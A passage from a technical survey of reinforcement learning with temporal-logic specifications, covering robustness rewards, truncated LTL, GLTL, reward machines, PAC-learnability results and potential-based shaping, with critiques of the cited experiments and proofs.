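No policy can have a higher satisfaction probability than one that maximises it, so these results show which agent had learned more by the time training stopped. Both papers explain the gap by partial credit. An agent that narrowly fails to alternate between two regions in time gets no reward under the probability objective, so it keeps searching at random until it succeeds. The robustness objective scores this agent higher than one that wanders about, and that difference guides the search. Robustness also ranks policies when the task is impossible and every policy has a satisfaction probability of 0.

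### Truncated linear temporal logic

Li and colleagues wanted a language for robots that learn in continuous spaces, and they set four requirements for it:

1. Designers can state tasks as predicates on the robot's state.
2. The language has a continuous measure of satisfaction.
3. Formulas apply to finite trajectories of any length, so a program can evaluate them on the data available so far.
4. Temporal operators can have time limits but do not need them.

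STL does not meet the fourth requirement because it forces the designer to set time limits. If a robot has to put a beer in the fridge, the designer must decide how long it may take to open the door, place the beer and close the door, even if the timing doesn't matter. A limit that is too tight for the robot's motors makes a feasible task impossible. Bounded temporal logic also requires time limits. LTL on finite sequences does not, but both logics use true-or-false propositions and have no robustness degree.

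Their own language, truncated LTL, meets all four requirements. It also adds an operator "then", where "φ then ψ" means that φ is true at least once before ψ is.

The score depends on the whole trajectory, so the agent receives it once, at the end of the episode. Li and colleagues used relative entropy policy search (REPS), which can learn from a single reward per episode. REPS samples a batch of trajectories, gives those with higher rewards exponentially more weight, and shifts the policy towards them, while limiting how far each update can move the policy.

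### The simulated arm and the toaster

The first two tasks use a simulated arm with three joints that moves in a plane. The agent sets the joint velocities, and the simulator adds noise. In task 1, the arm has to reach a goal and stay there without touching two obstacles:

◇□(distance to goal < 0.2) ∧ □(outside both obstacles).

In task 2, it has to visit a red, a green and a blue goal in that order, never return to a goal, and avoid three obstacles.

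Li and colleagues compared robustness with two hand-written rewards. The discrete reward for task 1 is +5 near the goal, −2 inside an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. For task 2, it is +5 for visiting the goals in the right order, −5 for the wrong order and −2 inside an obstacle. The distance-based reward is a weighted sum that increases as the arm approaches the correct goal and moves away from obstacles. In task 2, it also increases as the arm moves away from the other goals. Both hand-written rewards for task 2 also needed a record of the goals already visited.

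Training lasted 200 iterations with 200-step episodes for task 1, and 500 iterations with 500-step episodes for task 2. The paper lists 20 trajectories per iteration in one place and 30 in another. Each reward had four training runs with different random seeds. The weights of the distance-based reward came from a grid search.

In task 1, the well-tuned distance-based reward did about as well as robustness. In task 2, robustness did clearly better, and the discrete reward produced no useful policy because the agent so rarely received any reward. The hand-written rewards give feedback at every step, so Li and colleagues also tried them with a version of REPS that uses this feedback, but it helped only a little.

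In the third task, a physical Baxter robot had to put a piece of bread into a toaster. The agent controlled seven joints and the gripper, and cameras tracked the position of the hand. The formula has four parts: never hit the table or the toaster, eventually reach the slot, keep the gripper closed until then, and open afterwards. The comparison reward favoured keeping the arm near the slot and far from the toaster, with the gripper closed until the arm came within 3 centimetres of the slot and open from then on.

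Li and colleagues trained a policy on each reward for 80 iterations of ten trajectories. Each trajectory took about six seconds, for a total of about 80 minutes of movement per reward. They then ran each learned policy ten times. The policy trained on robustness succeeded every time, while the other policy failed to learn the task because it never timed the gripper correctly.

The learning curves are weaker evidence than these trials. Li and colleagues scored every policy by robustness, which only one group of policies had been trained to maximise. They chose it because the rewards have different scales and a positive robustness guarantees success. But a satisfaction rate would have had the same meaning for both groups without favouring either. In task 1 the rewards even describe different goals. On a finite trajectory, ◇□ depends only on whether the arm is at the goal at the last step. The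 discrete reward is given for every step at the goal, so it also encourages the arm to get there early, which does not affect the robustness score.

The simulated arm could also pass through obstacles during training, and the researchers removed the real toaster but left the table in place. Robustness then varied with how deep the arm had gone into an obstacle, whereas the discrete reward was −2 at any depth. Li and colleagues found that letting the arm pass through obstacles worked better than ending the episode at first contact, but the agent learned to avoid the toaster by repeatedly moving through the space where it would have been. A robot could not safely collect that information from a solid obstacle.

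The success rate on the real robot is the best evidence in the paper because it does not depend on the choice of score. But ten trials is a small sample, and a policy that works three times out of four would pass all ten about 6% of the time. The comparison reward was also a weak baseline. The slot is part of the toaster, so one term pulled the arm towards the slot while another pushed it away from the toaster. The balance between them depended on weights that the team tuned by hand, and they considered an exhaustive search infeasible on a physical robot.

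The printed reward for the toaster task contains an error too. It uses the larger of the arm's clearances from the table and the toaster, but the rules require the smaller. An arm inside the toaster is still clear of the table, so the printed reward would not penalise that collision. This may be only a misprint, since the method generates rewards from the rules automatically.

### What the minimum hides

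The rule for "and" takes the minimum, so only the least satisfied part of a task affects the score. Li and colleagues consider this an advantage because the agent always works on the current bottleneck. A weighted sum, by contrast, keeps rewarding the arm for moving away from the toaster even when there is no danger of contact.

The drawback is that progress on any part of the task except the lowest-scoring one goes unrewarded. A trajectory that scores −1 on both parts gets the same overall score as one that scores −1 and 5. Units also matter, because the gripper's position runs from 0 to 100 while the arm's distances are fractions of a metre. If the gripper is 10 units short of open and the arm is 0.3 metres from the slot, the score is −10, and moving the arm closer changes nothing until the gripper is within 0.3 units of its threshold. Li and colleagues avoided this by rescaling the gripper's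 values by hand, and left automatic rescaling to future work.

*A Policy Search Method For Temporal Logic Specified Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Li, Ma and Belta, 2017) replaces each maximum and minimum with a smooth approximation, using the same logarithm of exponentials as the earlier Q-learning work. The smooth minimum is −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βxₙ)). With β = 1, two parts with values −1 and −1 now score about −1.69 together, and parts with values −1 and 5 score about −1.00, so improving the second part raises the score. The smoothed score also has a gradient, which the method uses to improve each sampled trajectory.

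They tested it on a simulated vehicle, with 50 iterations of 40 trajectories each. It did about as well as REPS with unsmoothed robustness at reaching one goal and better at visiting three goals in order. Because the learning algorithm changed along with the reward, the experiment does not isolate the effect of smoothing. The printed formula for the first task wrongly uses the smooth minimum throughout, so it rewards the vehicle for always being at the goal instead of eventually reaching it.

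The smooth maximum is too high, by up to 0.59 for 200 steps with β = 9, the value Li, Ma and Belta use for their main results. A run that stays 0.5 short of the goal throughout could therefore score above zero, so a positive score no longer guarantees success. Smoothing can also change the best policy however large β is, although Li, Ma and Belta claim that the policy stays the same once β is large enough. Suppose an agent chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the two parts of its task have scores x and 2(1 − x). The true minimum is highest at x = 2/3, while the smoothed one peaks at 2/3 − (log 2)/(3β), which is lower for every finite β. A larger β reduces this shift but also reduces the benefit of smoothing. Smoothing also doesn't solve the problem of units, since the exponentials give even more weight to whichever part has the largest numbers.

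Partial credit can also reward the wrong behavior. Zhang, Liu and Belta (2022), in *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping*, trained two robots on a small grid to finish one of two jobs and then do a third together, with an automaton tracking their progress. With a reward only at the end, 70.2% of 500 training runs produced the best policy. A bonus based on how close the robots were to leaving the current automaton state did not help; the rate was 68.4%. When both robots had reached the site of the third job, walking away also counted as leaving the state, so it earned the bonus. Adding a second bonus for getting closer to the accepting state raised the rate to 83.0%.

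### A higher average with fewer successes

Even with perfect scaling and unlimited training, an agent that maximises expected robustness can choose the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always scores 0.1, and another scores 5 or −1 with equal probability. The agent chooses the second because it averages 2, even though it satisfies the task only half the time and the first satisfies it every time.

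Capping the score at 0.1 would fix this case but not the opposite one, in which large failures count for too much. In the two-route example, suppose the contact route touches the table lightly and scores −0.01. The slippery route scores 0.1 if it succeeds and −2 if the agent slips, which happens with probability p. Its average score is 0.1 − 2.1p, which is below −0.01 once p exceeds about 0.05. The agent then makes the same mistake as it does under a fixed penalty and prefers the contact route, which never satisfies the formula.

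Jones and colleagues claimed to prove that, for "eventually" formulas, maximising expected robustness also maximises the satisfaction probability under three assumptions. The main one is that states closer to the target region, or deeper inside it, tend to have higher robustness. But the proof varies the probability of success while holding fixed how good the successes are and how bad the failures are. The policy that scores 0.1 and the one that scores 5 or −1 differ in exactly those two ways. Both can exist in an environment that meets all three assumptions, with a shallow target region that is easy to reach and a deep one that is risky, so the claim fails.

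*Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the two objectives as separate problems, optimising a probability in one and an expected score in the other. Its measures include robustness in time as well as in space.

### Signal temporal logic in reward machines

In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) reject expected robustness as an objective because it may favour policies that do very well on a few trajectories but often violate the specification. They instead aim to maximise the probability of satisfying the specification, using a reward machine with clocks. When a formula sets a new deadline, the machine starts a copy of itself with a fresh clock. The agent's state includes the list of copies, which replaces the long position histories that the early Q-learning methods needed.

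The reward includes robustness only in a limited form. The machine converts the margin into a probability based on slight measurement noise. In the worked example, the target region runs from 3 to 5. A position of 3 counts as inside with probability 0.5, a position of 3.1 with probability 0.6, and anything from 3.5 to 4.5 with probability 1. Because the probability cannot exceed 1, increasing the margin beyond 0.5 adds no reward. For a single visit, the reliable policy, which always has a margin of 0.1, gets 0.6, while the one with margins of 5 or −1 averages 0.5.

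How well this works depends on the conversion. In the experiments, a margin of 0.1 counts as only 0.1 towards accepting transitions, so the reliable policy would have to stay in the region for several steps to earn the higher reward. A second version of the machine treats predicates as either true or false, which removes the trade-off. It satisfied the tasks about as often as the graded version, but usually with smaller margins.

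When a formula requires two things at once, the machine splits its probability between them and adds up the rewards instead of taking the minimum, so progress on one part earns reward even if the other part is failing. The reward can still favor a policy that never satisfies the formula over one that sometimes does. A policy that always misses one deadline can keep about half the reward, which is more than a policy gets if it succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. Bozkurt and colleagues prove only that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with certainty. This guarantee doesn't apply to a task such as ◇g, because the machine starts in a state that earns no reward, which keeps the return below 1.

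The results are nevertheless good. Bozkurt and colleagues tested the method in five simulated environments, from cart-pole to a robotic hand, with five training runs in each. In the easier task, a position signal had to go above 3 and then below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. The harder task also required a return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The comparison agents received robustness as their reward and had either a window of up to 500 past observations or a recurrent network that could learn what to remember. On the easier task, the agents trained with reward machines soon satisfied the formula every time, and the comparison agents matched them in only one environment. On the harder task, the comparison agents did much worse, while the agents trained with reward machines stayed at or near the best possible satisfaction rate.

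Reporting satisfaction rates avoids the bias in the 2016 learning curves. However, the comparison agents differed in both reward and memory, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by expected robustness from the difficulty of learning what to remember. The researchers also chose a scaling factor for each environment by hand, so the scaling problem remains. The memory list holds only 50 entries, and the machine counts anything beyond that as a failure.

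Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, combine the two ideas more loosely. STL formulas serve as the events that move a reward machine from one state to the next, and the designer chooses the reward for each move. Robustness only has to cross a threshold to trigger an event, so exceeding the threshold by a large margin does not automatically increase the reward.

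In their version of cart-pole, the cart has to visit a region on the left and then stay in one on the right while balancing the pole. The agent earns 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching the left region and 10 in the right one. Some agents stayed on the left and kept earning 2 per step. The team described this behaviour with the formula ◇[100,200]□[0,300](x < 0), which is true if the cart remains on the left for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. They added a second reward machine that ended the episode whenever the formula became true. The agent then learned the full task in all ten training runs, with a total reward of about 3,000, compared with about 800 for the agents that had stayed on the left.

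The numbers 1, 2 and 10 do not come from the specification. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues likewise adjusted rewards and penalties to balance their aims when they trained a simulated car to drive fast, avoid collisions and prefer the right-hand lane. Different values changed how often the car kept to the right.

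## Which specifications can be learned from finite experience

Even when a reward matches its formula exactly, it is unclear how much experience an agent needs before anyone can rely on its policy, and for many LTL formulas no fixed amount is enough.

Littman and colleagues illustrate this with the formula □g, "always g", where g marks a good state in which the agent starts. The agent has two actions, each of which keeps it in the good state with a fixed probability per step and otherwise moves it out. If an action's probability of keeping it there is exactly 1, repeating that action satisfies the formula with certainty. If the probability is 0.999, an agent repeating the action will almost surely leave eventually, so the satisfaction probability is 0.

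An agent that tries an action 1,000 times without leaving still can't be sure that the action never leaves, because an action that stays with probability 0.999 passes this test 37% of the time. A longer test would usually expose that action, but not one whose probability of staying is even closer to 1. The agent may therefore have to choose between a policy that always succeeds and one that always fails, without any data that distinguishes them.

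Discounted rewards don't have this problem, because a policy that is optimal in a sufficiently accurate model of the environment is also nearly optimal in the environment itself. This is a standard result called the simulation lemma. For □g, the guarantee holds only if the model is perfect.

### What expiry changes

In GLTL, each operator's time window closes at random, and this removes the sudden jump from 1 to 0. Let p be the probability of staying in the good state and v the satisfaction probability of □μ g. While the agent is in the good state, the window closes with probability μ, and the run satisfies the formula. Otherwise the window stays open, and with probability p the agent is still in the good state and faces the same situation again. This gives

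v = μ + (1 − μ)pv, and therefore v = μ/(1 − (1 − μ)p).

With an expiry probability of 0.1, v is 0.1/(1 − 0.9p), which is 1 at p = 1, about 0.99 at p = 0.999 and about 0.92 at p = 0.99. An error of 0.001 in the estimate of p now changes v by less than 0.01. If the agent never leaves in 1,000 trials, it can conclude with 95% confidence that p is above 0.997, and therefore that v is above 0.97.

The paper instead prints a formula equivalent to μ/(μ + pᵢ), where μ is the expiry probability and pᵢ is defined as the probability of staying. A perfectly safe action would then score only 0.09. If pᵢ is instead the probability of leaving, the formula is missing only a factor of 1 − μ in front of pᵢ. The paper's conclusion that small errors do little harm holds either way.

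### The finite-horizon theorem

The usual standard for learning from finite data is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ, samples transitions and outputs a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy must be within ε of the best one.

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) apply this standard to LTL. They call a formula PAC-learnable if a single algorithm meets the standard for every MDP and labelling function. The number of samples must be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, since the learner doesn't know them.

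"On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives" proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed finite horizon decides it, meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of any run settle whether the run satisfies the formula. The formula a ∧ ○a meets this condition because two steps decide it. The formula □g does not, because a run that has stayed in g for a million steps can still leave. Neither do ◇g and ¬b U g, because a run that has so far reached neither g nor b can still reach g later. So reaching a goal without touching a bad state is not PAC-learnable when written in plain LTL.

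Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of "always" formulas or the class of "eventually" formulas. Yang and colleagues' theorem goes further because it covers each formula separately, and so gives the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas.

The proof uses two environments, A and B. In both, the agent begins in a start state with two actions, and its task is ◇h, "eventually h". In A, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise, the agent stays in the start state and can try again. B is the same except that the two actions are swapped. In either environment, an agent that always picks the right action reaches h with probability 1 for any p > 0.

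1. Until the agent has seen an exit, both environments produce the same data. The probability that N samples contain no exit is at least (1 − p)^N.
2. Whenever a policy takes the agent out of the start state, the same action that leads to h in one environment leads to the dead end in the other. Its satisfaction probabilities in A and B therefore add up to 1, and no policy can come within ε of the best in both if ε is below one half.
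3. An agent that has seen no exit thus has at most an even chance of choosing a good policy in at least one of the environments. Its failure probability there is at least (1 − p)^N/2. For this to be no more than δ, N has to be at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, the agent needs at least 16 samples when p is 0.1, 1,609 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. No fixed number of samples is enough for every p. The bound applies even if the agent can sample any action in any state without first reaching that state.

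Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula without a fixed horizon. They show that each such formula has a run that repeats a pattern forever and satisfies the formula, but could switch at any point to an ending that violates it, or the other way round. For □g, such a run stays in g forever but could leave at any step. They label the states of the mirror-image environments so that waiting repeats the pattern and only one of the two exits switches to that ending. A run then satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches h, so the same lower bound applies.

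The other direction of the theorem is easier to prove. If H steps are enough to decide whether the formula holds, an automaton can track the formula, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. An existing algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps then gives the PAC guarantee. The automaton can be very large, but its size is constant for any given formula.

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, combining five ways of deriving rewards from LTL with three learning methods. One task was ◇h in a mirror-image environment, with p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 10 to 100,000 samples. The other was to reach a goal in a grid where some cells trapped the agent forever and the rest held it in place with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. They estimated how often each algorithm produced a policy within 0.1 of the best. With enough samples, this rate rose to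 nearly 1 at every setting, but the number of samples needed depended on the transition probabilities, and in the first task it increased as p fell. These results show that the algorithms in use at the time had this weakness, though no experiment can prove that every algorithm has it.

Agents can still succeed at such tasks despite the theorem. At p = 0.1, for example, they learn ◇h quickly. An agent that knows it is in one of the two mirror-image environments can even tell when it has learned enough, because the first exit reveals which one it is in. But nobody can say in advance how many samples that will take. The situation is worse for □g, because a perfectly safe action never produces an event that confirms it is safe.

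### Keeping a guarantee by assuming more or promising less

One remedy is to write a deadline into the formula, as in signal temporal logic. "Reach g within 100 steps" has a fixed horizon, so the theorem guarantees that an agent can learn it. Such formulas are long in plain LTL, where "g holds for 100 steps" takes 100 terms, but several languages have a shorter notation. However, the designer has to choose the deadline.

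Another option is to use prior knowledge of the environment. Suppose that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01. If the agent tries an action 299 times and never leaves the good state, it can treat the action as perfectly safe, because an action that sometimes leaves that state would have less than a 5% chance of producing this result. Yang and colleagues describe an algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues (2014) that gives a PAC guarantee if the user supplies this minimum probability. An algorithm by Fu and Topcu (2014) requires knowledge of how long the environment takes to settle into a steady state. In an unknown environment these numbers are usually unknown too, and if the minimum probability supplied is too high, the guarantee no longer holds.

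A learner can also report whatever accuracy it has achieved. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) take this approach for "eventually" formulas and others that a finite run can prove satisfied. Given a time budget, their algorithm returns a policy and a bound on how far the policy's satisfaction probability is from the best possible. The bound is always correct, but it may be 1, which gives no information because probabilities range from 0 to 1.

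### Objectives that depend less and less on the distant future

The remaining way to get a guarantee is to change the objective, as GLTL does. In 2021, Yang and colleagues did not know whether GLTL was PAC-learnable. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proved that it is by showing that it meets a general condition for PAC-learnability.

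An objective here is a function that gives every infinite run a score. It is uniformly continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward has this property. For example, with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 917 adds at most 0.01 to the return. The formula ◇h ("eventually h") lacks it, because two runs can agree for any number of steps without reaching h and still score 0 and 1 if only one of them reaches h later.

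Every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. Uniform continuity guarantees a step H after which the rest of a run can change its score by at most the tolerance, so the proof cuts each run off at H and gives it the score of one chosen continuation. The agent treats its entire history as its state and receives this score as a reward at step H, so an algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps can find a nearly optimal policy.

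This first result assumes that the learner can look up the exact score of any infinite run. The second instead requires the objective to be computable, meaning that a program can approximate the score to any desired accuracy after reading a finite part of the run. Every computable objective is uniformly continuous, and a program can calculate its horizon. Such objectives are PAC-learnable with finite computation as well as finite data.

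For GLTL, the horizon follows from the expiry probabilities. If all the operators in a formula expire at the same step, later steps can't affect the result. The probability that this has not happened within H steps is (1 − m)^H, where m is the product of the expiry probabilities. With expiry probabilities of 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.01, a horizon of 44 steps is enough for one operator, 459 for two and 4,603 for three. These are upper limits on the horizon needed, since the formula's result is often decided without all the operators expiring together.

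"PAC-learnable" is a weaker condition here than in the 2021 theorem. The number of samples still can't depend on the transition probabilities, but it no longer has to be polynomial. The general proof treats each possible history as a separate state, and an environment with five states and two actions has 10⁴⁴ possible histories of 44 steps. The proof shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but that number may be far too large to be useful. A specification MDP tracks the same formula with far fewer states, so a learner doesn't have to use the proof's construction.

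The condition also covers discounted reward machines and the methods that approximate LTL with discount factors close to 1. Any fixed choice of those factors gives a PAC-learnable objective. This is consistent with the 2021 theorem because the learner still lacks the information needed to choose factors close enough to 1 for the LTL formula itself.

Continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an objective to be PAC-learnable. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives a score of 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which each block of a's is longer than the last, and 1 to every other sequence. This objective is not continuous, but it is learnable because a policy without memory in a finite environment has zero probability of producing that sequence. Every such policy is therefore optimal, and a learner can output any of them. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in use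 that resembles this one, and conjecture that their condition covers most or all existing PAC-learnable objectives.

### The cost of expiry

An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying a GLTL formula may choose a riskier route because it is shorter. Suppose it can reach the goal g by a safe route of 50 steps or by a route of 10 steps with a 10% risk of hitting a bad state b. Under plain LTL, the safe route satisfies ¬b U g with probability 1 and the short route with probability 0.9, so the agent should take the safe one. Under GLTL with an expiry probability of 0.01 per step, the safe route satisfies the formula only if the window stays open for 50 steps, which has probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The short route satisfies it with probability 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.81, so the agent takes the short route.

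The agent would accept a much larger risk than 10%, because the two routes score the same when the short one fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A lower expiry probability makes the agent more careful, but it also makes the score more sensitive to small errors in what the agent has learned. In the "always g" example, a small error in p can change the score by up to (1 − μ)/μ times as much.

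| Expiry probability | Largest risk the agent accepts to save 40 steps | Largest effect of a small error in p on the score of □μ g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 9 times the error |
| 0.01 | 33% | 99 times the error |
| 0.001 | 4% | 999 times the error |

Expiry also weakens prohibitions. With an expiry probability of 0.01, a policy that is certain to cause a collision at step 500 scores 0.993 on □μ ¬b ("always avoid b"), because the window has nearly always expired by then. A policy with a 1% risk of an immediate collision and no risk afterwards scores 0.99, so the agent prefers the certain collision. This is a serious fault if the designer means "never". A deadline has the same weakness, because nothing that happens after it counts.

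These examples limit the claim that GLTL specifications are independent of the environment. The formula uses the same labels everywhere, and its meaning doesn't change with the transition probabilities. But an expiry probability that suits one environment may not suit another with longer routes, or even the same robot with a faster controller. If the controller makes twice as many decisions per second, the two routes take 100 and 20 steps, and the acceptable risk rises from 33% to 55%, although the physical task is the same.

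A designer can correct for this by setting the expiry probability per second and converting it to a probability per step. This still requires a rough idea of how long the task should take, which is much easier to know than the slip probability on which a hand-written penalty depends. GLTL therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, what the designer has to know about the environment.

### Learning in the limit

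Alur and colleagues proved that no reduction from "always" or "eventually" formulas to discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal, even if the reduction may add states and actions to the environment. When a task requires the plain formula, a learner therefore can't simply rely on the finite-sample guarantees for discounted rewards.

A weaker guarantee is convergence in the limit. The learner keeps sampling and outputs new policies from time to time, and with probability 1 their probabilities of satisfying the specification approach the best possible value. In 2021, Alur and colleagues listed as an open problem whether any algorithm could do this for every LTL formula.

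*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solved the problem in 2024. It translates the formula exactly into an average reward, so it also needed an algorithm that learns average rewards in every finite MDP. Earlier convergence proofs relied on extra assumptions about the environment that the translation usually violates. For example, a machine that has recorded two visits to a petrol station can never return to the state that records one visit.

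The algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. At stage k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the tolerance is 1/k and the permitted failure probability is 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the tolerance is small enough, every successful stage returns an optimal policy. So all the policies are optimal from some stage on, but the algorithm doesn't identify that stage.

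*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns tasks of the form ◇g without rewards. The algorithm guesses the minimum transition probability, which earlier PAC algorithms needed as input. At stage k, it sets the guess, the tolerance and the permitted failure probability to 1/2^k. It then builds a partial model of the environment from simulations and calculates upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability. Eventually the guess is low enough for the PAC guarantee to apply. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best one, any policy within that tolerance of optimal must be exactly optimal.

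The worst-case bound on this gap is tiny. For two states, two actions and probabilities in tenths, it is about 2 × 10⁻¹², and the tolerance would not get that small until stage 39. But in practice, on nine standard benchmarks with ten trials each, the learner's policies typically reached their final success rate at stage 2. On one benchmark, a version of the dining philosophers problem, the bounds needed to confirm that the policy was good only began to close around stage 16, long after the learner had found that policy.

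The 2024 theorem proves both that values converge and that every policy is optimal from some stage on. Palasamudram and colleagues say it ensures only that values converge, and describe their own guarantee as stronger. They add an expression for the stage at which policies become optimal, in terms of the environment's properties, and they implemented and tested the method.

They also argue that any algorithm for "eventually" tasks can be extended to all of LTL. In the product of the environment and an automaton, satisfying a formula amounts to reaching a set of states from which success is certain. This set depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. The agent lacks this same information in the "always g" example, where it has to know whether it can ever leave. If it keeps trying every action, it will eventually see every possible transition, but it can never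 be sure that none is missing. The extension therefore also holds only in the limit, and the experiments did not test it on formulas beyond ◇g.

Both algorithms rely on learned models of the environment, which can take a lot of memory. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, showed that ordinary Q-learning without a discount factor also converges for ◇g, provided the agent can't stay forever in any region outside the final states. The method fixes the value of the goal at 1 and of every other final state at 0. The usual convergence proof fails without discounting, but the expected time until the run ends can replace the discount factor. If this time is at most T steps, each exact update multiplies a suitably weighted error by at most 1 − 1/T. In the mirror-image environments T is 1/p, so the method converges there too, but the guaranteed rate of convergence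 approaches zero as p does.

They tested the method on the same nine benchmarks. A version that updates each run backwards, from its last step to its first, brought the error in its estimate of the best satisfaction probability below 0.01 on all nine and kept it there. Within 36 hours, the plain version did this on five and the staged learner on two. The backward version needed only 5 to 215 samples on six benchmarks, but these results are weaker evidence than they seem because the best satisfaction probability is 1 in each case. The first update of each value replaces it completely, so a single successful run can set the estimates to 1 all the way back to the start, whatever the true probability is. On a seventh benchmark, the true value is 0.00002, so the initial estimate of 0 is already within 0.01.

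The other two are a better test, with true values of about 0.55 and 0.5. The backward version needed about 10,000 samples on the first and 10 million on the second. The staged learner's error did not fall below 0.01 on either, but Chang and Bansal measured that error from the midpoint of the learner's bounds, and those bounds can stay far apart after the policy is good.

Three of the benchmarks contained regions where the agent could stay forever, and Chang and Bansal merged each region into a single state before training. Merging them requires knowing which transitions are possible. Chang and Bansal leave open how to learn in such environments without a model. This problem matters for LTL because satisfying formulas such as □g and □◇charged depends on such regions.

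The 2024 proof and both 2026 proofs assume a finite number of states that the agent observes without error, so none of them covers a robot that learns from camera images. No one has proved whether the 2024 theorem's exponentially large reward machine can be made smaller. For GLTL and other continuous objectives, the general theorem from 2023 does not establish which ones an agent can learn from a polynomial number of samples.

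## What makes a specification quick or slow to learn in practice

Whether an agent can learn a task is a separate question from how long learning takes. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor, and the office has only one door. The formulas ◇office and ◇(door ∧ ◇office) are then satisfied by the same runs, because the agent can't reach the office without going through the door. The finite-horizon theorem also gives the same result for both, since neither can be decided within a fixed number of steps. But the automaton for the second formula changes state at the door, so a reward machine can reward the agent for reaching it. With the first formula, the agent gets no feedback until it happens to enter the office.

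### Waiting for the first success

Suppose the agent in the bridge task has to collect its materials in a fixed order:

◇(wood ∧ ◇(iron ∧ ◇factory)).

An agent that moves at random might find the wood in one episode out of ten, and have the same chance of completing each later stage once it reaches it. It then completes the first stage in 10% of episodes, the first two in 1% and all three in 0.1%. If the only reward comes at the factory, the agent needs 1,000 episodes on average to receive it once, and until then every policy looks equally good. A fourth stage would raise the average to 10,000. Anything the agent has to avoid adds to the wait. If zombies end half of the otherwise successful attempts at each stage, the chance per stage drops to 5% and the average for three stages rises to 8,000 episodes.

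If the agent instead receives a reward after each stage and learns to repeat a completed stage nine times out of ten, it finds the wood after 10 episodes on average, the iron after another 11 and the factory after another 12. It also needs practice to make each stage reliable, but an extra stage no longer multiplies the wait by ten.

### Rewards for progress

The danger of rewarding stages is that the agent collects the intermediate rewards and never finishes, like the cart that kept earning 2 per step on the left. Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and each step from s to s′ earns a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the original reward. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

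(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel, and the remainder depends only on where the agent started. The returns of all policies therefore shift by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If an episode ends early, the last potential remains in the sum, so the potential has to be zero wherever an episode can end.

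Camacho and colleagues calculate potentials automatically. They treat the reward machine as a small environment in which the agent can trigger any transition at will, and calculate the best discounted reward v from each machine state. In their office grid, the agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without stepping on any decorations. With γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the agent has the coffee, 1 while it carries the coffee, and 0 after it delivers the coffee or steps on a decoration. Camacho and colleagues set Φ = −v, but a designer could also use Φ = v.

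| Step | Original reward | With Φ = −v | With Φ = v |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet: wander | 0 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| No coffee yet: fetch the coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No coffee yet: step on a decoration | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Carrying coffee: wander | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Carrying coffee: reach the office | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Carrying coffee: step on a decoration | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both versions preserve the best policy. With Φ = −v, for instance, fetching the coffee and delivering it in the next step returns 1.8, while wandering forever or immediately stepping on a decoration returns 0.9. With Φ = v, the first returns 0 and the other two return −0.9, so the gap is the same. But early in training, the agent reacts mostly to individual rewards, and Φ = −v gives a higher reward for stepping on a decoration than for fetching the coffee. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*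 (2026) instead gives higher potentials to machine states closer to the accepting one, as in the last column.

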